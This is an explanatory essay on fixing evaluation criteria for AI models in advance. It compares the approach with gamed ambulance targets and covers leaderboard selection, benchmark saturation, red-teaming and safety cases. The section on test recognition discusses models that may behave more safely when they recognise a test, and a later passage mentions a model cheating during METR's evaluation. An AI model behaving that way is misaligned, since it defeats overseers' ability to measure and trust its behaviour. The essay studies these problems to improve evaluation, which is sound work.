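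Some of England's improvement was false, because staff at about a third of the services had "corrected" response times by hand. The inspectorate estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had raised a service's result by at most 6%, compared with improvements of up to 20% since 1999. But Bevan and Hamblin worry more that each service applied its own definition of an urgent call. The share of emergency calls classed as most urgent varied fivefold between services.

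The inspectorate found the corrections by plotting every response time. The number of calls should fall gradually as times get longer, but some services had a spike at eight minutes and too few calls just after it. The percentage alone would not have shown this. Readers of AI tests could look for the same pattern if developers published every score. If graders rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100 and 60 counts as a failure, a large number of 59s would be suspicious.

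Staff can also meet a target without falsifying anything. *Space, place and (waiting) time*, an account of English health policy, describes hospitals that met limits on waiting times by treating the patients who had waited longest ahead of others with more urgent needs.

AI developers can also improve a score without improving the model. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. Some companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. To see how much this helps, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

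That gap is within the margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain it. But a company that always publishes its highest score benefits from chance every time. With this margin of error, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Meta's versions weren't identical, so its best one may also have been a better model. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the finding.

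### Models that recognise a test

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that leading models can often tell a test from real use. If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, it could meet a criterion during testing that it would fail in real use.

Developers often measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested by counting how often it says so in its reasoning. This count can fall even as recognition rises. According to figures that Donnelly and colleagues cite from UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3%. But when the testers asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 recognised the test in 12.5% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 45.5%. If the criterion had been that a model should mention the test in fewer than 5% of cases, Opus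 4.6 would have passed and Opus 4.5 would have failed.

Asking a model afterwards is an imperfect measure too, because the question may prompt it to consider something it hadn't noticed. Researchers also disagree about how much recognition matters. In some studies it changed how safely models behaved, and in others it had little effect on their answers.

Keeping test questions hidden prevents a developer from training on them, but the model still sees them during the test and may recognise that it is being tested. Evaluators could try to detect this recognition from the model's internal activity, but the methods Donnelly and colleagues tried didn't consistently do better than chance. For now, evaluators could make tests harder to recognise by basing them on real conversations. They could also check whether the model behaves the same way after release, and have outsiders repeat that check.

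### Criteria that go out of date

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. If a developer had set a criterion of 50% at the start to show that its model was unusually good at programming, meeting it would have been weak evidence by the end. If every new model scores above a threshold meant to rule out a dangerous capability, the test can no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

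Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the top models scored too close together to separate. They measured saturation with the index

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means the benchmark hardly separates them.

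The "nearly half" figure depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions. Treated as 100 questions, the benchmark has an index of 0.82, which they class as high saturation, but with all 10,000 counted, the index is almost zero. When they counted every question, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Their finding that older benchmarks are more saturated is therefore probably more reliable than the "nearly half" figure. Private test sets made little difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

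A developer can replace an outdated criterion and keep the benefit of setting criteria in advance, as long as it dates the change and makes it before the next result. In Wales, the government instead lowered the ambulance service's 75% target after the service missed it, to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. The service missed both lower targets, but if it had reached 60%, it could have claimed success, as with the lowered targets in Gauteng.

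An AI developer runs tests throughout training, so it may know how its next model is scoring long before the official test. If it changes a criterion, it should therefore disclose which scores it had already seen. Reporting the next model's results under both the old and new criteria would also show readers how much the change mattered. The developer could also decide in advance when to retire a test, for example once two models score above 90%, so that it can't retire the test just to avoid a bad result.

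### Dangers that nobody listed

A criterion can cover only dangers that someone has thought of. Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for any way to make a model misbehave, might reveal, for example, that the model gives bomb-building instructions to people who ask in Morse code. Testers can't specify such a finding in advance, but they can register who will search, for how long and with what access.

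A single transcript can disprove the claim that a chatbot never gives harmful help, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. Suppose a chatbot answers 2% of hostile requests at random, and red-teamers try 200 different tricks once each. About four will seem to work by luck alone. The developer can label these findings as exploratory, set a success threshold, and then test each trick on 100 new requests. A trick that worked by luck should succeed about twice, while one that exploits a real weakness should succeed many more times.

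OpenAI did something similar when it investigated whether models had memorised SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2's 31 unexpected successes suggested that they had, so OpenAI used a model to question models from three companies, including its own, and look for memorised answers. The search confirmed the memorisation but couldn't show how common it was in normal use, because the questioning model had seen the answers and could change its approach after every reply.

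Developers shouldn't wait for confirmation before responding to a serious danger. They can restrict a model as soon as red-teamers find a plausible attack, and then run the fresh test to decide what to claim about the attack.

If red-teamers stop finding new kinds of attack, this is some evidence that few remain. The Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to judge how many species they have yet to see, gives a rough measure. If the testers record 40 successful attacks, and 10 of these are of a kind that occurred only once, about a quarter (10/40) of their next successes should be of new kinds. The estimate applies only to attacks that the same testers would find using the same methods, so it doesn't cover a route that only the model would find.

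### Fixed criteria inside a safety case

Some developers prefer to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers judge the whole argument on all the evidence instead of checking whether one score passed a threshold.

This approach directly addresses most of the problems above. A developer has to explain why its test bears on the claim. It can add a newly discovered danger to the argument or give less weight to an outdated test. It can also combine evidence that no single threshold covers, such as test results, limits on who may use the model, and monitoring after release. METR reasoned this way about GPT-5.6 Sol when the model's cheating prevented METR from getting a reliable time horizon. Anthropic also turned to such arguments because it couldn't specify the decisive tests in advance.

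A developer that can weigh the evidence after seeing it can also explain away a bad result. If its chatbot fails a jailbreak test, the developer might decide that monitoring matters more, and reviewers would have no fixed rule to hold it to. Long arguments are also weaker than they look. If a safety case depends on eight independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the whole case has only about a 66% chance of holding.

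Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify every assumption in a safety case that relies on evaluations, and to have outside experts review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, the developer would have to stop developing the system. Barnett and Thiergart also believe that many of these assumptions can't be justified well today, so a strict regulator would probably halt the most advanced projects. Developers would object to being halted, but publishing the assumptions would help reviewers even without a rule requiring developers to stop.

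A safety case works best if it contains fixed criteria for the parts that testers can measure. For the invented chatbot, it might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Criterion fixed in advance | What reviewers still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks requests for hacking help. | At most one success in 473 attempts | Whether a 1% limit is strict enough |
| The test requests resemble real ones. | Experts shown one real and one test request pick the real one at most 60% of the time. | Whether attackers will change their methods |
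| Staff catch attackers who get past the filter. | Staff detect at least 18 of 20 staged attacks within a day. | Whether real attackers are harder to spot |
| Testers haven't missed a serious danger. | None, but red-teamers search for four weeks and report everything they find. | Whether the search was broad enough |

The criteria let outsiders check three of the four steps, and the argument explains why a chatbot that meets the criteria should be safe. Both are needed because a developer that published only the first row could meet its criterion while attackers used methods the test had missed, and one that published only the argument could adjust it to fit any result.

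Suppose the filter then lets five of the 473 attempts through. The developer might argue, perhaps correctly, that its staff would catch those attackers anyway. It should still report that the filter failed, date the new version of the argument, and test its monitoring again with new staged attacks before relying on that version to release the chatbot.
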